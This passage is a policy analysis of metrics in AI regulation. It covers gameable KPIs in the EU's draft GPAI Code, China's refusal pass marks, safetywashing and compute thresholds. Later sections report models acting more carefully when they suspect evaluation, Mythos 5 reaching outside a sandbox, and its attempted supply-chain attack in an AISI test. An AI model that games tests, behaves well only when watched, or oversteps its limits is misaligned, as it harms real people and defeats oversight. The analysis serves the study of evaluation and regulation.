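The reproduction target also favours evaluations that are easy to repeat. Another team can quickly rerun an automated set of questions, but it has to recruit new participants to repeat a human uplift study, which compares how far people get on a task with and without the model's help. The developer decides what counts as one evaluation. If it has reproduced four out of ten, it can report one of those four as three separate evaluations. It has then reproduced six out of twelve and meets the target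 without doing any new work.

The same weakness affects KPI 4.2.1, the share of identified risks for which the developer has defined an unacceptable tier, because the developer identifies the risks. A developer that lists eight risks and defines a tier for six scores 75% against a target of 100%, and it can reach 100% by leaving the other two off the list. The drafters limited this by making five risks compulsory: large-scale cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination; and loss of human oversight. But developers could still have dropped the less familiar risks, which a regulator is least likely to know about. Each extra risk would also have meant more work under the KPIs on mitigations, forecasts and comparisons of risk with and without safeguards, and no KPI rewarded a developer for finding one.

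KPI 4.3.1 measured the share of risk tiers for which the developer had either described mitigations or stated that none yet existed, with a target of 100%. A developer could have met the target by stating that no mitigations existed for any tier. There was a good reason to accept that answer, since a KPI that counted only descriptions of mitigations would have encouraged developers to invent some. But it meant that the score measured how complete the document was, not how well the developer could control the risk.

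The KPIs on staff time replaced a judgement about effort with a count of hours. KPI 10.4.1 concerned elicitation, which means drawing out what a model can do, for example by giving it tools, better prompts or extra training. Evaluators who skimp on elicitation can miss a dangerous ability that a determined user later finds. The drafters therefore wanted developers to put roughly as much effort into eliciting the most dangerous abilities as into their leading non-safety research. The target was 75% of the engineering hours of the largest non-safety project. This has an advantage over a fixed number of hours, because the requirement grows as the company puts more work into making its models capable.

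A developer whose largest project takes 40,000 hours would need to spend 30,000 on elicitation. If its engineers write software that cuts the elicitation work to 5,000 hours, that is only 12.5% of the largest project's hours and the developer fails, while a competitor that does the work slowly by hand passes. The developer could also halve the requirement to 15,000 hours by recording its largest project as two projects of 20,000 hours each.

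KPI 10.7.1 called for larger developers to spend 10% of their research hours on exploratory safety research, such as open-ended attempts to make a model misbehave. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that a firm will neglect such work when a regulator rewards only standard tests, so it made sense for the drafters to protect it. But managers decide what counts as exploratory, as safety and as research. Suppose a developer has 100,000 research hours, 6,000 of them spent on exploratory safety work. It could reach 10% by moving 4,000 hours from other research, as the drafters intended, or by relabelling 4,000 hours of routine reliability work. It could also reclassify 40,000 hours of other research as product engineering, which would leave 6,000 exploratory hours out of 60,000. The KPI might still have done some good. A safety team arguing for staff is in a stronger position if the company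 has promised a minimum, and relabelling on this scale would leave traces that an inspector could find.

The incentives look worst for the KPIs that required a positive assessment. The drafters asked developers to assess whether their safety framework was adequate and whether they were following it. KPI 15.2 required both assessments to be positive, and KPI 15.4 also required a positive assessment from an external auditor. Developers could use their own staff for the regular assessments, and the KPIs did not stop them from choosing an external auditor with a reputation for leniency.

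In a hypothetical set of 100 safety frameworks, 80 are adequate and 20 are not. A strict auditor approves 76 of the adequate ones and 2 of the others, so about 97% of the frameworks it approves are adequate. A lenient auditor approves all 80 adequate frameworks and 16 of the others, so about 83% of the frameworks it approves are adequate. Since 80% of the whole set is adequate, the lenient auditor's approval adds very little evidence that a framework is adequate, but it satisfies the KPI just as well as the strict auditor's. The strict auditor also rejects four adequate frameworks, which gives even conscientious developers a reason to avoid it.

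KPI 15.2 also conflicted with the drafters' stated purpose for the adequacy assessment, which was to help developers find shortcomings in their practices while there was still time to fix them. A developer that found any would miss the target. KPI 15.3 partly offset this by measuring whether the developer had addressed any concerns before the model's release or the next assessment, but a developer whose assessor raised no concerns would have nothing to address. KPI 15.5 measured whether a framework was comparable in rigour to those of other providers with similar risks. Every provider could meet that standard if they all weakened their frameworks together.

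KPI 10.12.3 could have penalised a developer for having a safe model. It measured the share of licensees (companies that license the model) that report "actionable evidence" about the highest-tier risks, with a target of 50%. If the model causes its licensees no problems, most of them will have nothing actionable to report. Taken literally, the target would have pushed the developer to collect trivial reports or to license the model to fewer companies.

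For other KPIs, the easiest way to improve the number was close to what the drafters wanted, so even a developer that cared only about the number would have done something useful. KPI 12.6.1 required every copy of a model's unreleased weights to have the listed security protections. A developer that had protected 90% of its copies could protect or delete the rest, and either would make theft harder. The KPI would not count a forgotten copy on an old server, but the drafters also asked for a register of every device that stores weights. A developer could not easily fake compliance with the 30-day limit on giving outside researchers access, because the researchers would know whether they had received it.

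### The commitments without a KPI

Only ten of the 19 Commitments on systemic risk had KPIs. Commitment 11, on safety mitigations, had none, though it covered the filters, refusal training and access restrictions that are supposed to keep a model from causing harm. Neither did Commitment 13, on when a developer should not proceed with a model, or the Commitment on reporting serious incidents. A developer with weak safeguards could therefore have met all 49 KPIs, as long as its assessors were satisfied.

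For mitigations, the drafters said they preferred an outcome-based approach to a fixed list that might become outdated. They gave no such reason for most of the other gaps, and said a missing KPI was "not a definitive decision" but a result of the time available. So the emphasis on process may partly reflect which KPIs are quickest to write. A KPI requiring an entry for 100% of risk tiers takes a few minutes to write, while one for safeguards would need an agreed set of attacks, rules on who carries them out, and a view on what rate of successful attacks is tolerable.

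The drafters knew that Measures and KPIs could be gamed, and wrote in the second draft that both should be "robust against misspecification or any attempts of circumvention", for example by "avoiding unnecessary use of proxy terms or metrics". The AI Office would monitor and review any that seemed vulnerable. The first draft had a similar passage, and the third draft applied it to Measures alone.

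Most of the numerical KPIs were still proxies, but it is harder to say whether they were unnecessary. An official could directly measure how well a developer had elicited its model's abilities only by knowing which abilities the developer had missed, and if anyone knew that, the developer would have found them too. Counting hours is a poor substitute, but the drafters had few better options.

### Why the drafters removed them

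The drafters' only direct comment on the removal is that they had sharpened the reporting Commitments instead, which doesn't explain why they dropped the KPIs. More generally, they said they had concentrated on streamlining, clarifying and simplifying the Code's structure. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) attributes the improvements to feedback on the previous version and doesn't mention KPIs.

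In the copyright chapter, the drafters moved some of the KPIs into the text of the Measures and dropped others, according to Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code*, a law firm's comparison of the two versions. Developers still had to name a contact for copyright holders, for instance, but no longer had to publish a summary of their copyright policy.

Several submissions show the feedback the drafters received. The *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code* presents the shared views of a group of unnamed model providers. Two entries in the German parliament's lobbying register, *Detailansicht des Regelungsvorhabens* (2025) and *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025), show that Google Germany filed the paper and sent it to the German federal government on 25 February 2025, two weeks before the third draft appeared. The providers objected to "a considerable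 number" of Commitments, Measures and KPIs, which they thought would create a complex and burdensome system and hold back emerging good practice.

Their specific requests were narrower. They wanted the drafters to make the regular assessments annual instead of six-monthly and to delete the KPIs on external auditors' verdicts, comparability with other frameworks, and sharing tools. They said the KPIs on sharing tools raised intellectual property and competition problems. They also opposed the KPIs on how companies allocate responsibility for risk, arguing that companies should decide this themselves.

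The companies objected to the rule that developers repeat all their highest-tier evaluations, and half of the others, every six months. They called the timetable arbitrary, said it would divert safety staff from more useful work, and proposed repeating evaluations only after material changes. Rerunning an unchanged test on an unchanged model may indeed reveal nothing new. But elicitation methods improve, so a model that seemed harmless may turn out to be dangerous six months later, even if the developer hasn't changed it. The companies' proposal would also let the developer decide whether a change was material. Officials can easily check whether a developer met a six-month deadline, but under the proposal they would have to argue about whether each change was material.

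In another passage, the companies themselves made the argument about proxies. The drafters had asked developers to document how many business users a model had, and the companies replied that this treats a model's reach as a stand-in for its risk and could disadvantage smaller providers.

A model with few users can be very dangerous, although the number of users matters a great deal for harms such as large-scale manipulation.

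*Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an unsigned paper from the same register, also argues the providers' side. It criticises the targets for engineering hours on the grounds that fixed percentages would lock in current methods of risk assessment when developers should be inventing better ones and automating them. This matches the example of the developer that fails because its software saves time. The paper proposes keeping the KPIs but making both them and the Measures more outcome-oriented. A third paper from the register, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, criticises the Code as a whole, warning that its rules could be too prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous, and would hamper Europe's ability to innovate.

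Opinion outside the industry was more favourable or concerned with other things. In *Comments in Response to European Commission Call for Evidence Survey* (2025), the Europe Technology Policy Committee of the ACM, the main international society for computing professionals, proposed a register of known violations that would extend the existing KPIs. It also recommended judging scientific rigour with a set of metrics whose effectiveness officials would regularly examine. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Brundage saw problems with the draft but judged that big companies could mostly comply with even the most intensive requirements, which counts against the claim that the requirements were unworkable.

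After the drafters dropped the KPIs, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) criticized the third draft for weakening transparency, copyright protection and the assessment of risks to fundamental rights. Its three main published concerns did not include the loss of the KPIs. CAIDP asked the drafters to replace phrases such as "signatories are encouraged" with firm commitments, but did not ask for numbers to measure those commitments.

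Pressure from developers probably contributed to the removal. They had objected to several KPIs by name, the drafters had already softened other parts of the Code after complaints from providers, and the change went in the direction the companies wanted. But neither the joint position paper nor *Key opportunities for improvement* asked the drafters to delete every KPI, as they did. The drafters may also have concluded that they could not finish 49 sound indicators in time, or that too many of the drafts were the unnecessary proxies they had warned about. Their published explanation is compatible with all of these reasons.

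Dropping the indicators did not satisfy the industry. The day after the third draft appeared, Euronews (2025) reported that technology lobby groups were still concerned. When the final Code came out in July, one of those groups, CCIA Europe, still described the burden on providers as disproportionate in its statement *AI Act* (2025).

### The case for keeping them

The main argument for KPIs, which the drafters gave, is that a developer should know what it has to do to meet a Measure. An elicitation target of 75% of the hours of the largest project is more specific than a promise to use "appropriate" elicitation, which can mean almost anything. Specific targets matter most to small firms, which have fewer lawyers to interpret vague wording. Four of the numerical KPIs had a separate target of zero for small and medium-sized enterprises, and seven of the 16 copyright KPIs did not apply to them.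 A start-up could see from the list, for example, that it was not expected to spend 10% of its research time on exploratory safety work.

KPIs would also have made developers easier to compare. If one developer reported that other teams had reproduced 10% of its highest-tier evaluations and another reported 60%, the AI Office would have a reason to ask the first why its figure was so low, even if both figures were inflated. When each developer describes its testing in its own terms, an official has to read every report closely to notice such a difference. Over several years, researchers could also have checked whether developers with better figures went on to have fewer serious problems. Without common figures, it is very difficult to find out which indicators are worth having.

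KPIs would also have made enforcement easier. If a developer repeated only 60% of its highest-tier evaluations within six months, an official could point to a missed target instead of having to win an argument about whether the testing was thorough enough against people who know the model much better. A missed KPI would have been useful evidence, though it would not have led straight to a fine, since the Code is voluntary. Article 56 of the Act still refers to reports measured against KPIs, although the Code now has none.

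These arguments support some of the 49 KPIs better than others. They are strongest where an official can check a specific action, such as repeating a test by a certain date, protecting every copy of the weights or answering a researcher within 30 days. Drafters can write such requirements into a Measure without calling them KPIs, and the final Code does so in places, for example with its six-monthly check on who has access to the weights. The arguments are weakest for percentages of a total that the developer chooses and for favourable verdicts from an assessor that it hires. Comparing two developers' figures for "state-of-the-art" evaluations, for example, means little if one has deleted its weaker tests and the other has been honest about them.

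### Numbers in the EU's earlier codes

The EU had already used indicators in voluntary codes for online platforms. The first two drafts of the AI Code listed the Code of Practice on Disinformation among their influences, but the third draft omitted it.

The older example is the code of conduct on hate speech that Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed with the European Commission in May 2016. The companies promised to review most valid reports of illegal hate speech within 24 hours. In each round of checks, civil society organisations reported posts for several weeks and recorded what the companies did. The companies removed 28% of the reported posts in the first round in 2016, 71% in 2020 and about 64% in 2022.

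The early rise suggests that the companies responded to the measurement, but it does not show that users saw less hate speech, because the reported posts were not a representative sample of posts on the platforms. A company could also have raised its removal rate by deleting lawful posts along with illegal ones. The later fall is just as ambiguous, since the companies may have become less diligent or the organisations may have reported more borderline posts.

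Platforms reported on themselves under the 2018 disinformation code. In 2020, the European group of audiovisual media regulators found that the platforms' data were not detailed enough for national regulators to verify. The European Court of Auditors concluded in 2021 that the code had fallen short of its goal of holding platforms accountable. A stronger version in 2022 added "service level indicators", figures that platforms report for individual member states, such as the number of fake accounts removed. That number is hard to interpret because it rises both when a platform gets better at finding fake accounts and when there are more to find. Academic reviewers of the first full set of reports, in 2023, again found missing and incomplete data.

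Outside organisations produced the hate speech figures, which gave them one advantage over the disinformation data and most of the KPIs in the AI Code's second draft. A platform could decide how to respond to a report, but not which posts the organisations reported or how they counted the results. An AI developer would have calculated nearly all of its own percentages, using evaluations, risks and working hours that it had classified itself.

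## Test scores as legal pass marks

China's rules for public chatbots and other generative AI services set pass marks for how a model behaves, unlike the KPIs that the EU's drafters abandoned. A provider must show that at least 90% of its model's answers to a set of test questions are acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of the questions it ought to answer.

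These pass marks appear in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards. Its successor, the national standard *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), took effect on 1 November 2025 and keeps all three figures.

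### How the Chinese tests work

The provider writes its own questions. Under the 2025 standard, it must keep three question banks and update them at least once a month, and it draws a random sample from each.

| Test | Minimum size of bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers | 2,000 questions | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions | 300 | At least 95% refused |
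| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions | 300 | At most 5% refused |

For the first test, people must judge one sample of answers and software must judge another, and at least 90% of each sample must pass. The human check matters because the provider also builds the software. If 18% of a model's answers are unacceptable and the software misses half of those, it will show a pass rate of 91%.

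The 90% mark applies to the model's raw answers, before any outside filter changes or blocks them. A provider therefore can't pass by adding a list of banned words to a bad model. But the score doesn't measure the safety of the product people use, which may be safer than the raw model.

The 2025 standard is formally optional, and *GB/T 45654-2025*, a catalogue entry from a company that sells translations of Chinese standards, lists it as "recommended". In practice, though, the tests are tied to a legal duty. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes the 2024 document as a standard for the security assessment in Article 17 of China's rules on generative AI. Providers submit their results when they register a service with the authorities.

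TC260 lets a provider carry out this assessment itself or hire another firm. If the provider does it, the people responsible for the company, for the safety assessment and for the legal part of the assessment must sign the report. A provider that misses a requirement has to explain why and how it plans to meet it, and the report then concludes that the provider partially meets the requirements. The document does not specify whether officials should accept such a report.

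Outsiders have little way of knowing how many models pass, because neither version requires providers to publish test scores. The editors of the English translation, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubt that the authorities can enforce the 2025 standard's stricter measures while Chinese AI companies compete so hard and release models so quickly.

### What counts as safe

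An answer is acceptable if it contains none of 31 listed risks. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations such as disclosing trade secrets, and seven concern other people's rights, including their health, reputation and privacy. Two apply only to sensitive services such as medical advice. The remaining eight are classed as violating "socialist core values" and include promoting terrorism and obscenity, but also inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and harming the national image.

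A higher score can therefore mean that a model has become less dangerous, or that it has become more careful about criticising the government. The minimum question counts give politics more weight. Each of the 17 risks under socialist values and discrimination must have at least 50 questions, while the risk of endangering someone's physical or mental health needs only 20. If a bank of 2,000 questions has only 20 on that health risk, a model that gives a harmful answer to all of them loses one percentage point.

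The limit on refusals also applies to political topics, because the questions that a model should answer must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. A chatbot therefore can't comply by declining to discuss Chinese politics, and TC260's document tells providers to guide their models towards "positive" content.

TC260's document sets no test or pass mark for the dangers that most worry frontier safety researchers. TC260 tells providers to pay close attention to AI that can deceive humans or copy itself, and to the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons, but it does not name these dangers among the document's 31 risks.

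### A floor and a ceiling on refusals

If a test only sets a target for refusing forbidden questions, a model can pass by refusing everything. The Chinese tests prevent this by requiring a model to refuse at least 95% of forbidden questions and at most 5% of legitimate ones, so it has to tell the two apart. Refusing at random doesn't work either, because a model that ignores what a question is about has the same expected refusal rate on both sets.

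Without a second measure, a useless model can beat useful ones. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, a test that asks a model whether records of AI agents' actions are safe or unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. If a share π of the records are unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" scores:

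F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

In R-Judge, π is 0.527, so this model scores 0.690. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 real models that Wang and colleagues tested, all of which could distinguish the records to some extent. The same constant answer scores only 0.5 on balanced accuracy, which averages a model's success rates on safe and unsafe records.

Figures from developers need the same pairing. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocked requests with Claude Fable 5.2, its main public model, than with the previous version. This could mean that the safeguards block fewer harmless requests, or fewer dangerous ones. Anthropic says the safeguards are as strong as before, but a regulator would need a measure of successful attacks to check that.

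A provider can still meet the two Chinese limits in several ways without making its model safer. The provider writes both question banks, so it can fill one with obviously forbidden questions and the other with obviously harmless ones. Neither bank has to include the harder cases in between, such as a nurse asking what dose of a drug is lethal, so a model may handle these badly and still pass. The list of subjects that a general model must be willing to discuss also doesn't mention virology or computer security, so a model could refuse every question about them without lowering its score.

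Averages can also hide a complete failure on one subject. If a bank of 500 forbidden questions has 20 on terrorism, the minimum for each risk, a model that answers all 20 and refuses the other 480 has a refusal rate of 96%. It would pass about 95% of the time on a random sample of 300 questions. A separate pass mark for each risk would prevent this, but with only 20 questions on a risk, one wrong answer would change the score for that risk by five percentage points.

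### Retesting and choosing the best result

A model that should fail can also pass by luck. Suppose a model's true pass rate is 88%, below the 90% pass mark. If its provider draws 1,000 questions from a very large bank, the number of acceptable answers will average 880, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.88 × 0.12), or about 10.3. To pass, the model needs at least 900, almost two standard deviations above its average, which will happen about 2.7% of the time.

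Now let the provider repeat the test and report only its best result. With *k* independent samples, the chance of at least one pass is:

1 − (1 − 0.027)^*k*

This comes to about 13% for five attempts and 42% for twenty. The provider does not have to falsify anything, because the sample it reports did score 90%.

A model is less likely to pass by luck when the question bank is small. With the minimum of 2,000 questions, each sample contains half the bank, so different samples share many questions. If the model always answers a given question the same way, its chance of passing is about 0.4% per attempt and 7% over twenty attempts. Chatbots usually vary their answers, which moves the chance back towards the higher figures.

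Banning retests would unfairly exclude some good models. A model with a true pass rate of 91% would miss a 90% pass mark about 12% of the time on a sample of 1,000, and a provider that has fixed a fault has good reason to test again. A better rule would count every attempt on the same version of a model. Over twenty such samples, a model with a true pass rate of 88% would give 20,000 answers, and its chance of averaging 90% would be practically zero. TC260 does not limit the number of samples or ask providers to report failed ones.

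Developers can also choose among models rather than samples. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) described this practice on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Some large developers tested several private versions of a model there and could choose to publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis, but the arithmetic is the same as for retesting. If a provider tested 27 versions, each with a true pass rate of 88%, at least one would reach 90% on a 1,000-question sample about half the time.

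Easier questions can raise a score by more than luck, which rarely adds more than two or three points on 1,000 questions. The minimum numbers for the 31 risks add up to 1,130 questions (17 × 50 + 14 × 20), which leaves the provider to allocate 870 of the required 2,000. Suppose a model gives acceptable answers to 85% of the 1,130 questions and 98% of the other 870, which the provider has made easy. Its overall pass rate is then about 90.7%. The minimum numbers don't stop the provider from making the 1,130 questions easy as well.

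The 2025 standard also suggests that providers collect questions that provoke risky answers, use them to improve the model, and then test it again. Fixing known faults makes a model safer, but the suggestion doesn't include keeping those questions out of the final test. A model that has learned to handle them may do no better on new ones, and only a test with new questions would reveal that.

### What a safety score measures

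A fair test with unfamiliar questions can still measure the wrong thing. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether safety benchmarks measure safety or just how capable a model is. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical knowledge. They then used a statistical method called principal component analysis to find the single combination of those scores that varied most between models. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it to give each model a capability score. They then compared each safety benchmark's ranking of the models with their ranking by capability score.

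A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. On every benchmark, a higher score is supposed to mean a safer model.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
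| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting tricks people use to get round refusals | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help with weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked general capability and the computing power used in training. They use the term "safetywashing" for presenting capability improvements as progress on safety.

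If a law set a pass mark on TruthfulQA, a developer could reach it by training a larger model, which it probably wanted to do anyway. The regulator would record an improvement in safety, but the larger model would probably also know more about biological weapons. A limit on weapons knowledge, by contrast, would get harder to meet as models improved, so the developer would have to do something specifically for safety.

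A property can matter for safety even if its benchmark correlates highly with capability. A model that makes fewer mistakes about drug doses is safer for patients, even if the only reason is that it is more capable. The objection is to rewarding developers for progress that would have happened without the rule. Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, since a test that measured nothing would also have one. The figures describe models from 2024 and earlier, and new training methods can change them.

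The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of subject. Two common measures of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy differed widely in their correlation with accuracy, which was 95.5% for the Brier score and only 20.1% for root-mean-square calibration error. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and two forecasters predict the weather. Anna always gives a 50% chance of rain, while Ben gives 90% before every wet day and 10% before every dry one. Anna is perfectly calibrated, because it rains on exactly half the days for which she forecasts 50%. Ben is slightly underconfident. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. Anna scores 0.5² = 0.25 and Ben scores 0.1² = 0.01. Ben scores better because he is more skilled at telling wet days from dry ones. A regulator who used the Brier score to encourage models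 that report their uncertainty accurately would mostly reward skill instead.

Later research found that safety benchmarks also often disagree with one another. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks meant to measure the same ability tended to rank models in a similar order, but those with the same safety label did not. A concept such as fairness may have several parts that vary independently, so the researchers don't conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made.

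Wang and colleagues found the same kind of disagreement when they ran three benchmarks for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with software tools) on 18 models. The small model Llama-3.1-8B had the best safety score on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task a model completes. But it did worst at recognising harmless records in R-Judge, labelling 96% of them unsafe. Its AgentHarm score may partly reflect incompetence, because a model that tries to help a criminal and fails can score as well as one that refuses.

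Wang and colleagues expected some disagreement, since the benchmarks test different behaviour. They object to using one of them as a general measure of safety, which is what a law with a single pass mark would do. Their study also shows the risk of relying on small samples. Among the first seven models, those that did well on AgentHarm tended to do badly at recognising harmless records (a correlation of −0.64), but among all 18 models the correlation was +0.02. A regulator who based a rule on the early result would have been addressing a trade-off that probably didn't exist.

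*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compared five benchmarks based on policy documents and found that a model's scores depended on the testing procedure. The benchmarks measured concrete harms fairly well but did much worse with harms that depend on norms or context. Many of China's 31 risks seem to depend on norms or context. Judges can probably agree more easily on whether an answer is obscene than on whether it harms the national image. A legal pass mark would at least need to specify the testing procedure as well as the score, since 90% under a lenient procedure may be easier to reach than 80% under a strict one.

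### Models that recognise a test

All of these studies assume that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. This assumption may not hold if the model recognises that it is probably being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. The problem resembles the carmakers' trick of reducing emissions during inspections, except that nobody has to program it. Language models learn from text that includes discussions of AI testing, and test scenarios often contain clues that they are artificial. A model that notices these clues may be more careful than it would be with a real user, so the tester will see only the careful behaviour.

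An overall score doesn't show how much a model's awareness of being tested affects its behavior. Suppose a model is given 1,000 test scenarios, identifies 900 of them as likely tests, and breaks a safety rule in 30 of the 1,000. The regulator sees a 3% failure rate wherever those failures occur. If they are spread evenly across the scenarios, awareness makes no difference, and the model may also fail 3% of the time in real use. If all 30 occurred among the 100 scenarios it identified as real, the more relevant rate is 30%.

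Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, examined a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 but with fewer safeguards. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

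In another test, the same model appeared much safer than an earlier one. Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computing environment). Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Under a hypothetical legal limit of 5%, Mythos 5.2 would pass and Mythos 5 would fail.

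The improvement may be real. Mythos 5 had broken into outside systems during earlier tests, so Anthropic had good reason to train its successors to respect such boundaries. The training may also have taught the model to behave well in scenarios that look like this one, or the model may have behaved well because it suspected a test. Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos 5.2 voices such suspicions more often than the company's other recent models, and that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

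The 96% figure can't settle the matter, because it comes from a different test and a model can consider that it might be in a test without changing what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a more relevant measure from Anthropic. Investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge model then scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. The judge model found that it had in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts from an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model. But cheema points out that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of whether awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

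Opus 5.5 went outside the sandbox in 3.3% of scenarios, almost the same rate as Mythos 5.2, although test awareness shaped its choices less often in the audit. The extra awareness in Mythos 5.2 therefore probably doesn't explain its low score. Awareness could still have lowered both models' scores, since 36% is already a large share.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether a similar improvement in AISI's own tests came from better training or from newer models recognising that they were being evaluated. If the developer and a government institute with access to the models can't settle this, an official with only a test score can't either. The fall from 39% to 3.1% shows that Mythos 5.2 can stay within its limits and usually does under those conditions, but it is weaker evidence about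 what the model does when it believes the situation is real.

### Why a failure tells more than a pass

Tests are still useful. Most of the problems above make a model look safer than it is, so they weaken the evidence from a pass much more than the evidence from a failure.

In a hypothetical group of 200 models, 40 are dangerous. A test catches only 20 of the dangerous ones, because the others detect the test or their developers have prepared them for it. The test also wrongly fails four of the 160 safe models. Of the 24 models that fail, 20 are dangerous, so a failure raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 20% to 83%. Of the 176 that pass, 20 are dangerous, so a pass lowers that probability only to 11%.

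In one of its own tests, AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations. In one incident, it attempted a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people rely on.

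In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A developer might object that a model that thinks people are simulated reveals little about how it would treat real ones. The researchers tested this objection by recreating the situation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

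Tests of dangerous abilities have a similar asymmetry, in that high scores are easier to interpret than low ones. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities in one of Anthropic's benchmarks. It could not have done this just by noticing that it was in a test. It may have remembered some of the vulnerabilities, which were already public, but a score that high is still strong evidence of skill. A low score could have meant that the model lacked the ability, that the testers failed to draw it out, or that the model held back.

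Unpublished tests solve some of these problems. A developer can't train its model on questions it has never seen, fill the question bank with easy ones, or run the test twenty times in private and report the best result. Ren and colleagues found some related evidence. Some older, fixed sets of deliberately tricky questions had come to measure little more than general ability, with correlations as high as 81.5%, while the jailbreak attacks still measured something else. But secrecy does much less to prevent evaluation awareness, since a model can recognise an artificial situation without having seen that test.

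A regulator can allow for the difference between passes and failures by making a pass necessary but not sufficient for release. A model that fails stays off the market until its developer fixes the problem, and one that passes must still satisfy other checks, such as monitoring after release. A law that treats a pass as proof of safety relies on the weakest evidence the test provides and gives developers the most reason to prepare for the test.

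## Compute and capability measures as triggers

Before a regulator can judge how well a developer performs, it has to decide which developers and models to cover. The main laws on frontier AI do this largely by the amount of computation used to train a model. This trigger only has to identify models that deserve a closer look, not show that they are dangerous, so it can be a cruder proxy than a pass mark. But it can still miss a dangerous model, which may then get no scrutiny at all. That is a worse error than covering a harmless model, which only creates unnecessary paperwork.

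### The thresholds in current law

The thresholds count the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), each an addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. The American export controls of the 1990s instead measured a computer's speed. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) gives the thresholds as 10²⁵ operations in EU law and 10²⁶, ten times as many, in California and New York.

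Under Article 51 of the AI Act, officials presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can argue that its model is an exception. In California, a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations is a "frontier model", and developers of such models have further duties if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

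Engineers usually estimate the computation for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, with a simple formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's learned numbers, and tokens are the words or word fragments it learns from. Training uses about six operations per parameter for each token, about two to make a prediction and about four to correct the error. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That is nearly four times the EU threshold but well under California's.

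A developer can calculate a model's training compute before training starts, whereas nobody can test a model's dangerous abilities until it exists. An inspector can also check this figure against the hardware. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, roughly the rate of an Nvidia H100 at 40% of its top speed, would need about seven million hours to perform 10²⁵ operations. With 10,000 such chips, that takes 29 days. If a developer used them for 29 days but declared only 10²⁴ operations, which take about three days, it would have to explain what the chips were doing for the other 26.

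### Where computation and risk come apart

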